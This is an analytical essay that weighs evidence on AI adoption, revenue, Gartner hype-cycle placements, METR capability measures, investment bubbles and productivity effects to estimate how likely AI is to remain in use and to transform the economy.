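Firms' plans have predicted AI adoption fairly well a few months ahead. At the start of 2025 about 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve says adoption at the end of June was in line with that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26, reports that firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and it did. Firms' plans in August 2024 were probably also accurate for the next few months, but The Economist could not infer much from them about the following year.

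Estimates of adoption depend heavily on who answers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% of firms in the Census data with a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. Both figures can be right, because large firms employ many people and employees may use a chatbot without their managers counting it. Surveys of executives give higher figures. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of about 6,000 firms in four countries found that 69% used some form of AI, with 78% doing so in the United States. The highest figure, 86% in October 2026, comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had completed its own training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) notes that this survey doesn't represent small businesses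 in general.

AI use is broad but often shallow. By May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with around 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Adoption was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that adoption was rising only among those with at least 20. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The executives in the four-country survey used it for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it. Even in Goldman Sachs's enthusiastic sample, only 15% had fully built AI into their main operations.

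Many unrelated industries used electricity, and this is one of the few features that might separate it from technologies that faded. AI now has that feature to some degree, since even retailers use it. But a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot depends on AI much less than a factory depended on its electric motors.

### How AI compares with faded technologies at their peaks

The Picturephone never had more than 453 customers, MakerBot sold 100,000 home 3D printers in seven years, and Meta's main virtual world had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in late 2022. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, more than 4,000 times the monthly figure for Meta's virtual world. Companies have reasons to inflate such numbers, but exaggeration would not explain a gap that large.

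Blockchain came closest to AI's level of use. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 16% of American adults had ever invested in, traded or used a cryptocurrency. But most of them held it hoping that its price would rise, whereas workers use chatbots to do tasks such as drafting reports.

AI's revenue stands out nearly as much. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News (2026). The Business Times reported that it had passed $40 billion by August 2026, and Axios later reported nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. By comparison, Meta's metaverse division took in about $2.2 billion in 2025, and annual sales at 3D Systems never reached $1 billion, even during the boom in home 3D printing.

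Revenue can mislead. Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, which overstates what a company has earned in a year. AI companies also sell to one another. Many spend more than they take in, and some customers may leave if prices rise to cover costs. Speculation can produce large revenue too. Revenue at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, dropped from $7.8 billion in 2021 to $3.2 billion in 2022, after cryptocurrency prices fell. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, kept increasing their spending while AI's reputation was falling.

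The twelve famous technologies that people promoted as the next great one give a rough likelihood ratio. None of the ten that faded or are still unresolved reached AI's combination of users and revenue, and Laplace's rule turns none in ten into one in twelve, or 8%. One of the two that succeeded, the internet, had comparable reach at the same age, since roughly a third of American adults were online a few years after the first popular web browser appeared in 1993. The other, computers, did not, because only a few hundred were in the United States four years after they first went on sale. Laplace's rule turns one in two into 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 50% ÷ 8%, or 6.

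With so few cases, that ratio could easily be wrong in either direction. Counting blockchain as a match would cut it to 3. If the true share were 2%, there would most likely still be no matches among the ten, and the ratio would be 25. But a ratio that high is probably too generous, because the ten include nothing like text messaging, which billions of people used but which did not transform the economy.

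### Where Gartner put generative AI

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Gartner (2023) put it at the peak of inflated expectations and predicted a "transformational benefit within two to five years". A year later Gartner (2024) put it past the peak, as businesses turned from excitement about the models to uses that would earn a return. By August 2025 it was in the trough of disillusionment, and BigDATAwire (2025) reported that only 43% of organisations thought their data was ready for AI. Gartner (2026) said in January that AI would stay in the trough all year. TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* reports a later forecast in which Gartner held the same view.

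| Year | Gartner's placement of generative AI | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Past the peak, entering the trough | $6 billion | 142 (December) |
| 2025 | In the trough | Over $20 billion | 150 (August) |
| 2026 | In the trough | Over $40 billion (August) | 167 (September) |

The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines AI models' results on many tests into one score. GPT-4, the best model when Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle, scored 126.

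Expectations of AI therefore fell while use, revenue and measured ability all rose. Gartner's curve shows expectations, and people can be disappointed with a technology that they use more every month. Gartner (2025) described generative AI features in October of that year as "ubiquitous" in the software that companies already owned, despite the trough. According to its analysts, firms in 2026 were mostly getting AI through their existing software suppliers instead of starting ambitious projects of their own.

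By The Economist's count, only about four in ten technologies that enter the trough of disillusionment recover. The estimate for generative AI should be well above 40%, because its use has doubled during the trough, while many of the technologies that never recovered were losing what few users they had.

Gartner's charts had also begun to rate different kinds of AI separately. In May 2026 it assessed 30 generative AI technologies and found none on the plateau of productivity, Digital Today reported, though applications such as coding assistants were climbing the slope of enlightenment. In July, in *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), Gartner expected AI assistants and applications to reach the plateau soon. In September its Japanese branch put "frontier AI" and "agentic AI" (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) at the peak, and a method of letting chatbots look things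 up in documents in the trough, according to @IT's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期”* (2026).

So anyone who checks these charts in 2036 could report that generative AI faded or that it flourished, depending on which label they follow. Some of the failures may well involve agents. In October 2026 Gartner (2026) found that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and that more than 60% expected to within two years, but also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Cancellations don't necessarily mean a technology is fading, since a company may try five projects and keep three.

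### Measured performance

AI's performance has improved faster than its adoption. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The figure was three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure longer times.

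Several technologies that faded also had impressive results on some measures. Later superconductors worked at much higher temperatures and Concorde flew as fast as its designers intended, but the price of superconducting wire and Concorde's cost per seat held them back.

For AI, the limiting factor may be reliability. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a day, someone has to check its work, which can take nearly as long as doing the job. METR also publishes the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, which is much shorter than the 50% length but has also been growing quickly. If unreliability is the obstacle, it is shrinking, unlike Concorde's fuel bill. Performance is therefore some evidence, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2, but weaker evidence than the graphs suggest. It also overlaps with the evidence from use, because people use AI more when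 it gets better.

### Investment and bubbles

In January, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI would reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, 44% more than in 2025, and it has since raised the figure to $2.7 trillion. More than half of the January total was for infrastructure such as servers. About 1% was for AI models themselves, perhaps partly because Gartner defines that category narrowly. In July, Gartner expected spending on generative AI models to reach $28 billion in 2026, according to figures in Business News This Week's *Gartner Forecasts Worldwide AI Platforms and Models Market to Grow 63 percent* (2026). By August, OpenAI alone was reporting annualized revenue above that, so Gartner probably counts chatbot subscriptions elsewhere.

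Data-centre spending shows what investors expect, and investors also expected a great deal from Concorde and the metaverse. The returns on AI are far from certain. Mint reported in November 2025 that AI would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to justify the planned investment, compared with about $50 billion at the time. Gartner (2026) estimated in mid-October that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return. That would be $1.7 trillion a year over the five years from 2026. Gartner also warned that if spending continues at its current pace, owners might have to write down over $3.5 trillion of infrastructure, meaning record it as worth less than they paid.

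The economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explained in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) how hindsight can create the impression, which some people take from the railways and the internet, that a bubble is a good sign for a technology. In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be. While only a few firms use it, the risk to the whole economy is small, so investors demand little extra return for bearing it, and good news raises share prices. As adoption across the economy becomes likely, investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money, so they demand a higher return and prices fall.

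The result looks like a bubble even though everybody in the model behaves rationally. But the pattern appears only in hindsight, among technologies that succeeded, because those are the ones for which the good news kept coming. Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on two such successes, American railways before the Civil War and the internet. Investors living through such a boom can't predict the fall or know that they are in a revolution. If the model is right, a boom in share prices reflects good news about a technology, but a forecaster who has already counted that news (the users, revenue and performance) shouldn't count the boom as well.

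Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) compares 88 major technologies over about 150 years, some with bubbles and some without. Bubbles were more likely when a technology's prospects were uncertain, inexperienced investors were paying attention, companies that specialised in the technology sold shares, and there was a good story to tell. None of these factors concerns how useful the technology turned out to be. The book is better evidence than a list of famous bubbles because it includes technologies without them. But its sample consists of major innovations, so although it can show that an important technology doesn't need a bubble, it can't show how often bubbles form around technologies that come to nothing.

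The twelve famous technologies give a rough idea of how far a bubble should move the estimate. Shares or coins soared and crashed for at least three of the ten that did not succeed (fuel cells, home 3D printing and blockchain) and for both of those that did. Laplace's rule turns these counts into 33% and 75%, which makes a bubble a little over twice as likely for a technology that succeeds. On its own, a bubble would raise a 5% estimate to about 11%, but most of that increase disappears once the forecaster has allowed for use and revenue.

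### Effects on output and profits

If AI will transform the economy, its effects should eventually show up in what firms produce and earn. So far these effects are small. In the four-country survey, 89% of firms reported no effect of AI on their productivity between 2023 and 2025, and the average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. Over 90% reported no effect on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, though 60% expected no effect.

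McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Gartner found that only 22% of organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units or put it at the centre of their plans.

AI's effects ought to appear soonest in software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If both figures describe the same developers, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may be improving existing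 products in ways that downloads don't capture, but the simplest explanation is that writing code was not the main limit on how much useful software people produced. People still have to decide what to build, test it, and find customers.

The newest assessment supports the same view. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) writes that the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Stanford University hosts, concluded in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way". By her account, the study also found that making models larger is running into limits, and that the chip maker Nvidia alone accounted for over 15% of the gains in American shares in 2025.

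In *High hopes*, the blogger klementoninvesting compares the four-country survey to a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever is on their minds. Optimists point to the quick rise in adoption, from 61% to 71% of British firms in about a year. Sceptics point out that the easiest gains should have come early, and they amount to 0.3%. Evidence that is equally likely whichever side is right has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

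The missing productivity gains are only weak evidence against the claim that AI will be as transformative as electricity. Power stations were selling electricity in the 1880s, but American factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around electric motors. In 1987, over 30 years after companies began buying computers, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. If 90% of technologies on that scale show no clear effect on productivity in their first few years, and 98% of other technologies show none, the likelihood ratio is 0.92, which would lower an estimate of 40% to 38%.

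### What follows for each claim

AI will very probably stay in use. Most of the uncertainty in the original 20% to 70% was about whether a hyped technology would ever come into wide use, and AI already has. The remaining risk is that people will abandon it, as they have abandoned other popular technologies. About 25 million people in France used Minitel, a terminal for looking things up and shopping over the telephone line, before its operator shut it down in 2012. Pagers also fell out of wide use. But both were replaced by something that did the same job better, and whatever does a chatbot's job better than today's chatbots will almost certainly be AI too. Governments banned leaded petrol and DDT after decades of use, but only for some purposes and because of specific harms. A probability of about 95% that people will still use AI widely in 15 years seems reasonable, and would remain so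 after a crash in AI shares.

The claim that AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet is now plausible but not established. A likelihood ratio of 6 raises the 5% base rate to 24%. A forecaster who starts from 10%, because information technologies have done better than others, gets to 40%. The generous ratio of 25 raises the same two starting points to 57% and 74%, and the sceptical ratio of 3 raises them to 14% and 25%. About 40% is a fair middle estimate, and the flat profits barely reduce it. Much of the disagreement among informed people could come from reasonable differences over how unusual AI's early growth is.

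Evidence about users and revenue adds little support for the claim that AI will change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, beyond making it likelier that AI is a general-purpose technology. Around 17% of past general-purpose technologies were central to the rise of farming or industry. Multiplying that by the 40% chance that AI is a general-purpose technology gives about a 7% chance of a change that large, which is several times the 2% base rate but still unlikely.

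Raising the estimate much further would take evidence that AI can speed up invention itself, and there is some. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who originally worked on those questions rejected both results. If such evidence is two or three times as probable in a world where AI matches the industrial revolution as in one where it doesn't, the estimate rises from 7% to between 13% and 18%.

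The small productivity gains lower the estimate, especially for anyone who expects the change within a decade. If only half of the technologies that transform the economy that quickly would show as little effect after three years as AI has, the 7% falls to about 4%. Raising the estimate from 7% to 50% would take evidence 13 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A chatbot with 800 million users and a company with $40 billion in sales are both much weaker evidence than that, because a technology the size of the internet would probably also have both.
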